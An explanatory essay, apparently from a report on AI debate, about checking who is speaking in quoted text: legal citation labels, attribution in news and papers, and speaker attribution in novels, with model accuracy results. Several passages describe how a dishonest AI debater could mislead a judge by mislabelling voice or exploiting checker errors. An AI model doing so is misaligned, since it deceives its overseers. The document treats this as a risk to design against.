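American lawyers quote earlier court decisions to judges who may not have read them, and a decision published under one case name can contain several people's views. The majority opinion explains the result. A judge who disagrees can publish a dissent, and a judge who agrees with the result but has something to add can publish a concurrence. Even a majority opinion includes remarks, called dicta (singular dictum), that the court did not need in order to decide the case. Only the ruling that decided the case, called the holding, can bind later courts.

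*The Bluebook*, the standard American guide to legal citation, requires lawyers to add a note in parentheses, such as "(dictum)" or "(Smith, J., dissenting)", when they rely on anything other than the majority's clear holding (rule 10.6.1). Readers take a quotation without a note as the court's own ruling, much as school debate judges take an unlabelled quotation as the author's own view. If the court was itself quoting someone, the lawyer should name that source where possible (rule 5.2).

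### One citation, piece by piece

In 2017, police in Syracuse, New York, searched Anthony Fudge's car after an officer smelled the drug PCP, and they found cocaine. On appeal, his lawyer argued that a smell alone could not justify the search. An earlier New York case, *People v Darby*, went against this argument. Justice NeMoyer wrote in *People v Fudge* (2021) that the lawyer's brief quoted page 115 of *Darby* to suggest that the police in that case had relied mainly on seeing what looked like drug dealing. The brief did not mention that the quoted language came from Justice Rosenberger's dissent.

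A correctly labelled citation would have looked like this:

> *People v. Darby*, 263 A.D.2d 112, 115 (N.Y. App. Div. 2000) (Rosenberger, J.P., dissenting)

The case is in volume 263 of the second series of reports ("A.D.2d") from the Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeal court. It begins on page 112, and the quoted words are on page 115. The first parentheses give the court and the year. The second show that Rosenberger, a presiding justice ("J.P."), wrote these words in dissent. If a lawyer leaves out the second parentheses, the rest of the citation is still accurate, but the reader will think the court wrote the passage.

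Lawyers must also note when the passage they quote is itself quoting another source. Georgetown Law's *Some Common and Obscure Bluebook Errors* (2026) gives the example of a 2015 Supreme Court case, *Gelboim v. Bank of America*, whose citation ends "(quoting Catlin v. United States, 324 U.S. 229, 233 (1945))". This shows that the court was repeating words from its own 1945 decision. *The Bluebook* requires only one level of this, so if the 1945 decision had taken the words from an older case, the lawyer would not have to name that case.

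### A heading or an argument

A reader can check the label "dissenting" by finding the quoted page and looking back to the name at the start of that opinion. In *Darby*, the majority's closing summary is on page 114, so the dissent must begin within about a page of the words that Fudge's lawyer quoted. The heading of a long dissent might be thirty pages back, but the reader can jump to it without reading the pages in between. The check is harder when a judge concurs in part and dissents in part, because the heading doesn't show which part a sentence belongs to.

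A reader checking the label "dictum" has to decide what the court's decision depended on. The *Fudge* appeal included such a dispute about *Darby*. Fudge's lawyer claimed that the smell of PCP in *Darby* had merely contributed to the grounds for the search. The *Darby* majority gave that reading some support when it wrote that the distinctive odour "was enough, when combined with the officers' other observations and knowledge". NeMoyer disagreed and thought the majority "could not have been clearer". He took the other observations to be about the smell as well. He pointed out that the majority never mentioned any drug dealing, and that it closed by saying the search was justified once the court accepted the officers' testimony about the odour.

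NeMoyer's reading is probably right, but to defend it he had to compare several passages and notice which facts the majority had left out. He needed only one sentence to say that the quotation came from the dissent.

Lawyers can also disagree about how to label a passage whose meaning is plain. NeMoyer added, beginning with the word "Parenthetically", that Fudge would have lost even under the dissent's reasoning in *Darby*. One lawyer might call this dictum, since NeMoyer had already rejected the argument. Another might call it an alternative holding, meaning a second reason that would have been enough to decide the point. *The Bluebook* treats these as different labels. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes separating binding reasoning from dicta as particularly difficult because the original court does not label them, and adds that the binding rule is an abstract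 concept rather than text that a program could find.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often lawyers agree on which passages are dicta, or how often models identify dicta correctly. *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of American cases with a label for each sentence, has a single category for rules, laws and prior holdings, and none for dicta.

The nearest figures come from related tasks. For *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two people with training in French civil law read 1,015 passages from court decisions, each paired with an article of law, and decided whether the court had applied the article without naming it. They agreed on 66.6% of the passages. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third expert settled the disagreements and found that 43.4% of them concerned passages that only described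 facts or a party's claims, with no reasoning by the court. Some of these disagreements were therefore close to disagreements about who was speaking, since a reader who mistakes a party's claim for the court's reasoning has attributed the argument to the wrong speaker.

People agree more on narrower questions. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three annotators judged whether citations supported the claims attached to them, and all three agreed on six of the seven hardest examples in one shared set. But the researchers had made those citations wrong on purpose, and real disputes are usually less clear-cut. Agreement was also high in *CuRIAM* (2023), a study of Supreme Court opinions, for two categories that quotation marks and parentheses usually signal. This suggests that a label is easy to check when punctuation or a heading shows the answer, but neither shows whether a passage is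 dictum.

Models may tend to answer when they should say they don't know. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave them lists of possible holdings that left out the one the court had relied on. Most generative language models still picked one, some in more than four out of five cases. The most cautious of the specialised decision models did so in fewer than one in three. A model that checks voice labels would probably need explicit instructions that it can answer "unclear", and testing to confirm that it sometimes does.

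### What happened to two lawyers

In the 2021 *Fudge* opinion, NeMoyer criticised the lawyer's reading of *Darby* and wrote that "worst of all" she had failed to tell the court that the words came from the dissent. He also criticised her for claiming that no New York appeal court had ruled on the question, and for accusing a police officer, without evidence, of lying, so it is hard to know how the court would have reacted to the missing label alone. The opinion mentions no fine.

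Newman and Ahmuty (2021), in *Ethical Considerations on Appeal*, cited the case to warn lawyers that they must identify a dissent when they quote one. New York courts can impose sanctions of up to $10,000 for a single occurrence of frivolous conduct, but Newman and Ahmuty thought that public damage to a lawyer's reputation was a far greater punishment.

Less than three months after their article appeared, the court vacated the opinion on its own initiative, having first dismissed the lawyer's motion for reconsideration because she had no standing to bring it. The replacement, *People v Fudge* (Appellate Division, Fourth Department, 2022), upheld the conviction in one paragraph and criticised nobody. The judges gave no reason for the change and did not say that the earlier account of the brief was wrong. The 2021 opinion still illustrates how an unlabelled dissent can mislead, but it is no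 longer a precedent for punishing the use of one.

This also shows that a voice label can name the right speaker without showing that the speaker later withdrew the words. Newman and Ahmuty quoted the court exactly and attributed the words correctly, but the court later took them back. In a legal citation, a lawyer must add separately, at the end, that a decision was vacated. A character in a story can likewise change his mind fifty pages later, and an essayist can abandon a claim in her conclusion. In both cases, someone checking the label against the few surrounding lines would find nothing wrong.

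The other lawyer, Mikki Graves Walser, worked for the US Department of Justice. In a dispute over customs payments, the government had filed papers late and asked the Court of International Trade to accept them anyway. Judge Friedman later wrote that Walser, who signed the motion, had misquoted two judicial opinions and failed to quote fully from them. She had also added emphasis to one quotation without saying that it was hers. According to the Federal Circuit's opinion in *Precision Specialty Metals, Inc. v. United States* (2003), the trade court found that she had "omitted directly relevant language" from what she presented as precedent. The trade court formally reprimanded her under its Rule 11, which makes lawyers answerable for the papers they sign, and the Federal Circuit upheld the reprimand.

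Quote checking would catch words cut from the middle of a quotation, but it would miss the problem in *Fudge*, where the court never complained about the wording. Walser's reprimand is good evidence that courts will punish misleading cropping, but not that they would punish a lawyer who quotes a dissent in full and forgets to label it.

A reprimand costs a lawyer no money, but the Federal Circuit, reversing one in a different case, observed that any formal sanction damages a lawyer's professional reputation. The threat works partly because lawyers expect readers to check their sources. The North Carolina Bar Association's *(Cleaned Up) Citations* warns that many judges look up the authorities in a brief to see whether the lawyer has represented them accurately. In the AI debates over hidden texts, the judge cannot look up the source, so someone else has to check that the debaters have represented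 it accurately.

### "(Cleaned up)"

Labels also take up the reader's time, and lawyers have complained about this for years. When one court quotes another, it may add brackets to change a word or an ellipsis to drop one. If a later court quotes that passage and alters it again, the marks and the notes explaining them accumulate. Jack Metzler (2017), in *Cleaning Up Quotations*, proposed that lawyers remove the inner quotation marks, brackets, ellipses and citations, and write "(cleaned up)" after the citation, with the option of leaving out the earlier case's name. By using the phrase, a lawyer would promise that the changes were only for readability and that the quotation was otherwise faithful.

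In one of Metzler's examples, cleaning up cut a sentence and its citation from 48 words to 35, and in another from 70 to 52. The 13 words saved in the shorter example would be nearly 9% of a debater's 150-word turn in Khan and colleagues' experiments. That is a lot of space to spend on labelling one quotation, especially if the source of the inner quotation makes no difference to the argument.

Naming the original source of a quotation within a quotation often makes no difference. Metzler argued that a court adopts earlier words as its own when it uses them in its opinion, so a later reader needs to know only that this court used them. The North Carolina Bar Association illustrates this with a state supreme court decision that quoted two earlier decisions of the same court. Naming the earlier cases would add no authority to the words.

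Judges took up the idea quickly. Metzler counted more than 150 opinions that had used "(cleaned up)" by the end of March 2018. Justice Thomas brought it to the Supreme Court in *Brownback v. King* in February 2021, according to *Archive for the ‘Quotations’ Category*, part of a blog on legal citation. None of the briefs in the case had used it.

The objection is that readers can no longer see who wrote which words, or what the writer changed. The North Carolina Bar Association reports that some critics of *Brownback* said Thomas had used a cleaned-up quotation to "transform a distinction into a definition". If the critics are right, the label signalled that nothing important had changed when something had. Readers could discover this only by opening the earlier case, which the label was supposed to make unnecessary.

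The citation blog also gives an example where the inner marks are useful. In 2015, Thomas quoted an earlier decision that was itself quoting a federal law, and he kept the inner quotation marks. They show that Congress chose the words, which a court interpreting a law needs to know. Recovering that information without the marks can take a lot of work. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), which covers decisions of Germany's constitutional court, does not include a task for separating the court's own assertions from sentences copied from a law. That would require comparing each sentence with the law as it stood at the time, and the old texts are not yet available at scale.

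Metzler's argument depends on the court having adopted the words it quotes, but courts also quote words they reject. In the 2021 *Fudge* opinion, NeMoyer quoted the phrase "[t]his is a case of first impression" from the defence brief and called it "astoundingly inaccurate". Suppose a lawyer quoted the phrase, dropped the inner marks and cited *Fudge*. The words would match the source, and the heading would correctly show that they appear in the court's opinion, not a dissent, but the reader would attribute to the court a claim that it had rejected. Metzler's proposal does not allow this, because it covers only words that a court has quoted from an earlier decision. A careless or dishonest lawyer could still do it, and a reader who saw "(cleaned up)" would have no reason to suspect it.

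*The Bluebook* accepted the practice in its 22nd edition in May 2025 but changed the phrase to "(citation modified)". According to *Cleaned Up Quoted Quotes and The Bluebook*, the guide suggests that "(cleaned up)" lacks "a definite meaning in practice". The new phrase isn't much more informative, because readers can tell that the lawyer has removed something, but not whether the missing quotation marks enclosed the words of a court, a legislature or the losing side.

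AI debate could avoid some of this trade-off. Khan and colleagues' program ignores punctuation when it matches a quotation against the original text. Once it has found the passage, it could restore any missing quotation marks before the judge sees the quotation, without using any of the debater's 150 words.

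## Separating an author's claims from reported claims in news and research papers

A court opinion names its judge in a heading, and lawyers put quotation marks around the words they copy, but journalists and researchers often restate other people's claims in their own words. Readers then have to notice a phrase such as "according to" to see whose claim it is. A debater quoting non-fiction must therefore label the passage either "authorial assertion" or "cited opposing view". Linguists and computer scientists have marked similar distinctions by hand for about twenty years and have measured how well people and programs can draw them.

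### Source, cue and content

In "Critics of the dam say the valley has no groundwater", the critics are the source, "say" is the cue, and the claim about groundwater is the content. *Assessing Partisan Traits of News Text Attributions* (2019) describes this three-part format, which comes from PARC, an annotated collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Another collection, PolNeAR, covers election campaign reporting and, according to *DirectQuote* (2021), marks attribution "in a very broad sense".

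If a debater quotes only the content of a reported claim, a checker can often find the source and the cue in the same sentence of the original. But a writer may name the source once and then report its claims over several sentences, as in "The critics have two complaints. The dam cost too much. The valley has no groundwater." The last sentence has no cue, so a checker who reads it alone will take it for the author's own claim.

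Trained people can identify sources reliably. For *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (2023), a journalist and an undergraduate assistant marked the sources in 1,304 articles. On 50 articles that both marked, their kappa was above 0.85 for detecting sources and above 0.82 for attributing sentences to them. The journalist had coached the assistant until they usually agreed, so two people without that coaching would probably score lower. The two readers of French court decisions had a kappa of only 0.33 on their task.

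### How far the author commits to the claim

Identifying the source of a claim doesn't show whether the author agrees with it. Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky's FactBank (2009) is a collection of texts annotated with this information. For each event, such as a company closing a factory, it records how certain the event is according to a particular source. *Provenance for Linguistic Corpora Through Nanopublications* (2020) counts six main values on FactBank's certainty scale.

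Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, explain the scheme with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The sentence's author is committed to the claim that the company said this, but not to the claim that it is phasing out the routers. Only the company is committed to the second claim, so FactBank would mark the phasing out as true for Trurit and unknown for the author.

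A sentence can contain claims from more than one source. If a journalist writes, "The mayor said that engineers believe the valley has no groundwater," the journalist vouches only for the claim that the mayor said this, not for the claims that engineers believe it or that the valley has no groundwater.

| Claim | Journalist | Mayor | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor made a statement about the engineers | Presents it as true | No view given | No view given |
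| The engineers believe there is no groundwater | Leaves it open | Presents it as true | No view given |
| The valley has no groundwater | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Believe it, if the mayor is right about them |

A debater could quote "engineers believe the valley has no groundwater" and label it as the engineers' view. That label would omit the mayor, who may have misunderstood the engineers or made them up. A useful label has to name everyone between the claim and the author. *The Bluebook*'s rule of naming only one earlier source would leave somebody out here.

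Small changes to the cue alter these commitments. If the journalist had written "falsely said", she would be rejecting the mayor's account of what the engineers believe, though not necessarily the claim about groundwater. If the mayor had said that the engineers "know" there is no groundwater, he would also be claiming that there is none, since nobody can know something false. A checker who identifies the right source can still misread the author's attitude by missing one word.

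Murzaku and Rambow gave FactBank sentences to several language models without training them on the task. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds, on a scale up to 100. OpenAI's o1 scored highest on the author's commitments, at 78.9, while the highest score on the commitments of sources inside the text was only 25.3, by DeepSeek R1. In both cases a separate program had first picked out the events.

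The lower score probably understates how well the models could check labels. An answer counted as right only if the event, the source and the degree of commitment all matched. Of the 326 errors that Murzaku and Rambow list for R1, 150 involved missing an event or marking one that FactBank did not. A label checker wouldn't face that problem, because the debater has already chosen the words. But in another 123 errors, R1 got the source wrong, often by naming the author when the claim belonged to someone in the text. A dishonest debater would want a checker to make this mistake. These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may do much better.

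The two non-fiction labels have no equivalent of FactBank's "unknown" value. The journalist neither asserts nor opposes Trurit's claim about its routers. The right label would be "cited opposing view", but a judge who sees the word "opposing" will think the journalist disagrees. Neither label fits well when the author agrees with a source, either. Labelling the source and the author's attitude separately would be clearer, for example "Trurit's claim, author takes no position".

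### Why researchers cite each other

Research papers contain many claims by other people, which their authors usually attribute to their sources. In the late 1990s Simone Teufel developed argumentative zoning, which labels each sentence of a paper by its role in the paper's argument. The scheme separates the author's own work from other people's work and from general background, and has a category for sentences that contrast the author's work with somebody else's. Teufel and her colleagues later sorted citations into 12 classes by the author's reason for citing.

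Later schemes are mostly simpler. *MultiCite* (Lauscher, Ko and colleagues, 2021) used seven purposes for citations: background, motivation, uses, extends, similarities, differences and future work. Nine graduate students marked 12,653 passages in about 1,200 computational linguistics papers. They could give a passage several purposes and choose as many sentences as they needed to explain the citation.

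People found this harder than identifying sources in news. When Lauscher and colleagues showed 54 of the marked passages to annotators who had not seen the papers before, the annotators named at least one of the recorded purposes 76% of the time. For a different group of passages, people were given the purpose and had to find the sentences that expressed it. Their F1 was only about 64 out of 100.

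Lauscher and colleagues then tested how much text a program needed. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and counted an answer as right if it included at least one correct purpose. RoBERTa was right 75% of the time when given only the sentence containing the citation, and 79% when given the sentences the annotators had marked. With nine consecutive sentences, its accuracy fell to 68%, presumably because most of the sentences were about something else.

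The average doesn't show the results for the cases that matter most for label checking, where the annotators had needed two sentences to explain a citation. In those cases, RoBERTa was right only 46% of the time when given the citing sentence alone, 59% when given three consecutive sentences, and 70% when given the marked sentences. Current models are far better at ignoring irrelevant text, so nine sentences may no longer be too many, but a model still can't find a citation's purpose in a sentence it hasn't been given.

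Newer models still make errors on this task. In *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025), the best open model prompted with examples was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which correctly classified 80.7% of citations on SciCite and 66.9% on ACL-ARC, an older collection. SciCite provides a single sentence for each citation, according to Lauscher and colleagues, while ACL-ARC has no marked context. The two collections also use different categories, so the gap doesn't show how much the context mattered.

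Even a perfect citation classifier would not be quite enough to check speaker labels. A citation classed as "background" could refer to a finding that the author accepts or a theory that she thinks is obsolete. "Differences" might mean only that two papers used different data. To check a label, somebody has to ask directly whether the author accepts the quoted claim.

### Taking a report for an assertion

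Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who says "the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy" uses the words to make a claim, while someone who replies "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate" mentions them to reject that claim. A model that treats both as the same claim would mislabel the voice in almost any refutation.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can tell when a text uses harmful language and when it only mentions it. The models were given pairs of online texts, each made up of a text containing hate speech or misinformation and a reply that mentioned and opposed it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation, but made the opposite mistake only about 4% of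 the time. A label checker with this tendency would often accept the label "authorial assertion" for a view that the author had rejected.

An earlier model, GPT-3.5-turbo, made the opposite mistake more often. It classified half of the misinformation as mention, but only 8% of the replies to misinformation as use. Anyone using a model to check labels should therefore measure the two kinds of mistake separately. An average would not show whether the model's mistakes help debaters who present reported views as the author's or those who present the author's own claims as merely reported.

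Gligorić and colleagues also had the models classify whether each text was itself misinformation. GPT-4 labelled 25% of the replies with quotation marks as misinformation and 10% of those without, although quotation marks should have made the distinction easier. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to quote harsher language. The models did better when a reply used blunt words such as "lying" or "fake". An academic's statement that an opponent's argument "may require some qualification" would be harder to classify.

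Better instructions helped a great deal. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of the use-mention distinction and some examples, and told it to reason step by step. It then labelled 4.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation, down from 10.2%, and 1.6% of the replies to hate speech as hate speech, down from 8.9%. It also missed slightly more of the genuinely harmful texts. Commercial products may still confuse use with mention. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, found that five content moderation services flagged too much speech opposing hatred. This confusion may explain only part of the problem, because the services also relied heavily on the names of social groups.

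A model can also go wrong by attending to whether a claim is true when the question is who believes it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on a set of questions called KaBLE. In one task, a user says "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asks "Do I believe that?" and repeats the statement. The answer is always yes, even if the statement is false. When the statement was false, the models confirmed the user's belief only 54.4% of the time. They did better, at about 80.7%, when the false belief was another person's. The second figure is more relevant to voice labels, which usually concern another person's belief, but the models were still wrong in about one case in five.

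Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, repeated the first-person task on ten newer open models, with 500 true and 500 false statements and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models still showed the weakness, but it depended on the wording. They were 28 percentage points less accurate on false statements than on true ones with "I believe" and 50 points less accurate with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points more accurate on false statements with "I seriously doubt".

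Nguyen and Salim think the models confuse two tasks, checking the fact when they should report the belief. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, the models mainly checked the fact in 43% of answers. On false statements, these answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. The link between the wording of the reasoning and accuracy could have been a coincidence, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For "believe" and three similar expressions, forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, and requiring it lowered accuracy to 37%.

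This is good evidence that the models could do the task but were answering a different question. The tests did not include the leading closed models or claims reported in articles. Still, the result suggests a simple precaution for AI debate. A judge is trying to work out what is true, and that habit caused the mistakes here, so it would be safer to check the label in a separate request, with an instruction to ignore whether the claim is true.

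### When the rejection comes later

A checker needs some of the surrounding text, because a quotation alone rarely identifies its author. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave models isolated quotations, and even GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet named the author only about a quarter of the time. The amount of text needed depends on how soon the author comments on the view.

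In MultiCite's test set, the annotators needed only one sentence to explain 84% of the citations, and no more than four for 99%. These figures can understate how much context a checker needs, because the annotators marked each passage separately. If a paper describes a theory on page 2 and rejects it on page 9, the two passages would normally count as different citations with different purposes, and a checker looking only at page 2 would miss the rejection.

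Athar and Teufel (2012), in *Detection of Implicit Citations for Sentiment Detection*, tried to detect these later comments. Athar read papers that cited any of 20 chosen works and marked every sentence that mentioned the cited work, including those that referred to it only as "it", "this approach" or the name of a program. He found 86 negative sentences among those with a formal citation, but 368 when he counted every mention. A search for the author's name and the year would therefore have missed more than three-quarters of the negative sentences.

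Athar and Teufel suggest that researchers soften criticism of their peers' work by praising it first. A debater can exploit this by quoting the praise and stopping before the "however". Labelling the praise as the author's own claim would be correct, but the judge would get the wrong idea of the author's opinion of the work.

More than 60% of the positive and negative mentions fell within a window of four sentences. At 25 words a sentence, that window is about 100 words, which is short enough to check for every quotation, but it could miss nearly 40% of an author's opinions about the cited work. The NSDA's three-page window would catch more of them but require roughly nine times as much reading.

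Looking for later mentions of the cited work is more efficient than widening the window. Of the 203,803 sentences Athar marked, only 3,760 mentioned the cited work, or about four out of 197 for each pair of papers. A checker who knew where they were could read everything the author said about the work in about 100 words. But indirect mentions are hard to find, and Athar and Teufel's program had an F1 of only 51 out of 100 on them. A current model with the whole paper should do much better.

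A program can find an author's later references to a view most easily when the view has a name. If an author mentions "the Xerox tagger" forty times, the program will find most of the mentions. But if an article quotes critics who say a valley has no groundwater, the rebuttal may be a table of well depths that mentions neither the critics nor the word "groundwater". Only someone who understood the argument would connect the table to the critics' claim, and they would probably have to read the whole article.

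Some authors use irony to reject a claim they report, without ever stating the rejection, as in "The mayor, that celebrated hydrologist, assures us the valley is full of water." The sentence contains a source, a cue and content, so it looks like a neutral report. A reader who knows that the mayor used to sell carpets will see that the author is mocking him, and someone who doesn't know may still suspect it from "celebrated". A window of one sentence is enough here, provided it includes the description of the mayor.

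Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) is much harder to label. Its supposed author recommends that the poor of Ireland sell their children as food. He reports that an American acquaintance has assured him that a healthy one-year-old is "a most delicious, nourishing, and wholesome food". A checker following the news researchers' method would name the American as the source and "assured" as the cue. It would then find that the author agrees enthusiastically, and every nearby sentence would support that answer.

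Near the end of *A Modest Proposal*, the narrator dismisses some other remedies, such as buying Irish-made goods, which Swift had urged in earnest years before. A reader who knows this can see that Swift wanted the dismissed remedies. Without that knowledge, even someone who read the whole essay would have to rely on the assumption that no sane clergyman would recommend eating babies, which is correct but doesn't appear in any check window.

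## Finding the speaker of a line in a novel

Fiction looks easier to label than an ironic essay, because most modern stories put characters' words in quotation marks. The marks around "There is water under us, plenty of it" show that somebody is speaking, but working out who may take longer. Literary scholars who want to compare how characters talk across thousands of novels can't identify every speaker by hand, so they use programs, and they have measured how often the programs are right. Their results give some idea of how well a program could check a claim like "Paul says" in a debate.

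Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) report the best of these results in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*. They tested their program on the Project Dialogism Novel Corpus, 22 classic English novels in which people have marked the speakers of more than 35,000 quotations.

### Explicit, anaphoric and implicit quotations

The corpus sorts quotations by how the narrator introduces the speaker. In one of Michel and colleagues' examples, the line "What is wrong? You would kill me" is explicit because the narrator names the speaker with "Sarrasine cried". The reply, "A snake, it's horrifying", is anaphoric because the narrator adds only "she said", and the reader has to look elsewhere to find out who "she" is. Quotations are also anaphoric if the narrator describes the speaker, as in "the old man said".

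In implicit quotations, the narrator doesn't introduce the speaker at all. They are common in conversations, where the writer expects readers to keep track of whose turn it is. The line about thrill tourists in the Tangier debate was implicit, so Debater B could credit it to Paul without contradicting any "said" in the text.

### One pass over a whole scene

Before the program looks for speakers, an older program called BookNLP picks out mentions, which are the words that refer to characters, including names, pronouns and descriptions. BookNLP also groups the mentions that seem to refer to the same person, such as "Mr Bennet" and a "he" that refers to him.

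Michel and colleagues' program then divides the novel into overlapping windows of up to 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. An encoder, a language model that turns text into numbers instead of writing more text, processes each window once. It produces a list of numbers for every token, and these depend on the surrounding words, so "she" on one line gets different numbers from "she" on the next. The program represents each quotation and each mention of a character by the numbers for its first and last tokens. A small neural network scores every quotation in the window against every mention in it. For each quotation, the program picks the highest-scoring mention and labels the character it refers to as the speaker.

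The Sarrasine example contains five mentions: "You", "me", "Sarrasine", "her" and "she". For the first line, "me" and "Sarrasine" are both right answers, since they refer to the speaker. During training, the program converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If "Sarrasine" scored 3, "me" 2, "she" 1 and the other two 0, the right answers would have a combined probability of about 85%. Training adjusts the encoder and the scoring network to increase this probability (strictly, the average of its logarithm over all the quotations in the window).

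Earlier programs of this kind handled one quotation at a time, so they processed a scene with thirty lines of dialogue thirty times. Michel and colleagues process all thirty lines in a single pass, a method they call joint scoring. They tested both methods on novels left out of the training data and compared them with Llama-3-8b, a general language model prompted to name the speakers.

| Method and window | All quotations | Explicit | Anaphoric | Implicit | Seconds per novel |
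|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scoring, 500 tokens | 92.7% | 98.8% | 91.6% | 86.9% | 0.68 |
| Joint scoring, 1,000 tokens | 93.5% | 98.9% | 93.2% | 88.2% | 0.41 |
| Joint scoring, 2,000 tokens | 94.5% | 99.3% | 95.5% | 89.3% | 0.43 |
| One quotation at a time, 2,000 tokens | 92.6% | 98.9% | 91.6% | 86.9% | 10.81 |
| Llama-3-8b, 4,096 tokens | 89.8% | 94.9% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 400–2,800 |

The program is almost always right when the narrator names the speaker. Even with the largest window, it gets about one implicit quotation in nine wrong.

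Shrinking the window from 2,000 tokens to 500 raises the overall error rate from 5.5% to 7.3%. The rate rises most for anaphoric quotations, from 4.5% to 8.4%, presumably because the name behind a "she" can be a page or two back. Keeping most of the accuracy with a smaller window matters more for a short story than for a novel, because a 2,000-token window covers more than a quarter of a typical story in Khan and colleagues' debates, while a 500-token window covers about a fourteenth.

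Joint scoring was both faster and more accurate, and Michel and colleagues examined the encoder's numbers to find out why it was more accurate. Before any training on quotations, the encoder already gave similar numbers to distant mentions of the same character. Training on one quotation at a time reduced this ability, while joint training preserved more of it. They consider this explanation plausible but unproven.

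Llama-3-8b was far slower, taking between 7 and 47 minutes per novel on the same kind of graphics card. But it is a small model from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the leading models of 2026 would be. They would probably be much more accurate than Llama-3-8b, but cost more to run than the encoder.

### Help that a debate checker might not have

The times in the table exclude BookNLP's work, which Michel and colleagues treat as preparation. They did time the whole process on LitBank, a collection of passages from 100 books, and it took 5.5 seconds per book on an older graphics card. LitBank includes only about the first 2,000 tokens of each book, so if they timed those passages, the preparation must take far longer than the scoring.

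Grouping pronouns with names beforehand is worth the effort. When the joint-scoring program could choose only from names, its accuracy with a 1,000-token window was 85.0%, compared with 93.5% when it could also choose pronouns and descriptions. *GraphLit* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to represent characters, did not group pronouns with names because the step is resource-intensive and its results are unreliable.

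The program also had a correct list of each novel's characters, with their alternative names. It used the list to throw out groups of mentions that mixed up two people. A new story doesn't come with such a list, although a model could draw one up. The LitBank test didn't use one. Joint scoring got 77.5 out of 100 on that test, compared with 68.1 for the original BookNLP, and it got 81.3 when people had corrected the grouping of mentions. These scores measure how well a program groups quotations by speaker, so they aren't comparable with the 94.5%. They suggest that a good part of the remaining error comes from mistakes about who "he" and "she" refer to.

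The main results exclude characters with fewer than ten mentions, who speak about 9,000 of the quotations. The program identified the correct speaker for 92.3% of these, so including them would lower the overall accuracy by only about half a point. That is reassuring for short stories, where even an important character may have few mentions.

A more awkward problem is that the program always names somebody, even when the speaker is missing from the text it reads. For about 2% of the quotations, the 2,000-token window contained no usable mention of the real speaker, so the program had no way to be right. A debate judge would see the wrong name with no warning that the speaker was unclear.

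Michel and colleagues caution that 22 classic novels are a narrow sample, and that contemporary fiction may set out dialogue differently. A book's fame could also affect accuracy. A large language model may have been trained on *Pride and Prejudice* and many discussions of it, but it is less likely to have learned who says what in an obscure science-fiction story from 1956.

The 94.5% is an average over every quotation by a major character in the corpus, but a dishonest debater can choose which line to quote. If a story had 200 implicit quotations and the program made mistakes at the rate in the table, it would name the wrong speaker for about 21 of them. A debater who had learned during training which kinds of lines the program tends to mislabel might need only one of those errors.

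### Telling speech from narration

If a program named the wrong speaker for a line such as the one about tourists in Tangier, the label "character speech" would still be correct. Michel and colleagues' program took the start and end of each quotation from the corpus, so their main test didn't involve telling speech from narration. That is usually easier than choosing between a dozen characters, so the 94.5% doesn't measure how accurately a program could check the label.

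Most programs identify speech by looking for quotation marks. In *NightmareDiscourseBench*, Carroll, Kirilloff and Leigh (2026) collected passages in which this goes wrong. They took about 3,000 words from each of 12 novels and looked for direct discourse, meaning a character's exact spoken, thought or written words. Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740), for example, has no quotation marks around speech. Pamela writes, "Said he, Why don't you wear your usual clothes?" and then gives her own answer after "I said". A program that relies on quotation marks would miss the whole conversation.

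Quotation marks can also surround the narrator's words. The narrator of Edith Wharton's *The Age of Innocence* remarks that in New York it was "not the thing" to arrive early at the opera. No character says this, and Carroll and colleagues treat the phrase as the narrator's irony. That label is right, but the opinion belongs to fashionable New York. A debater who quoted the phrase to show that arriving early really was wrong would be misreading Wharton, even with the correct label.

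Two undergraduates who had already worked on the project for six months marked the passages separately. They agreed on 96% of the stretches of text they marked, including all of them in seven of the novels, but on 79.5% in *Pamela*. People can therefore label direct speech fairly consistently even without clear typographic marking, and very consistently with it.

BookNLP, which looks for quotation marks, had an average F1 of 77 out of 100 on these passages. On three older collections it scored between 74 and 88. Some of its errors come from disagreements about what counts as speech. For example, LitBank's annotators left out the words of a talking parrot in *The Awakening*, though the parrot is addressing a main character. Debaters are more likely to quote letters and newspaper articles, which are common inside stories. Carroll and colleagues count a character's letter as direct discourse,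 and a debater should label it as character speech for the same reason, which is that the narrator hasn't vouched for its contents.

The stories in Khan and colleagues' debates presumably use quotation marks in the ordinary way, so a program could check most labels on dialogue by finding the quoted passage in the original text and looking for the nearest quotation marks. This would catch a debater who dropped the marks from Harlan's speech and labelled it a narrator report.

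It would not catch a debater who quoted indirect speech or thought, where the narrator reports a character's words or thoughts without quotation marks. For example, a debater could quote "the well was dry" from "Nobody on the crew believed the well was dry".

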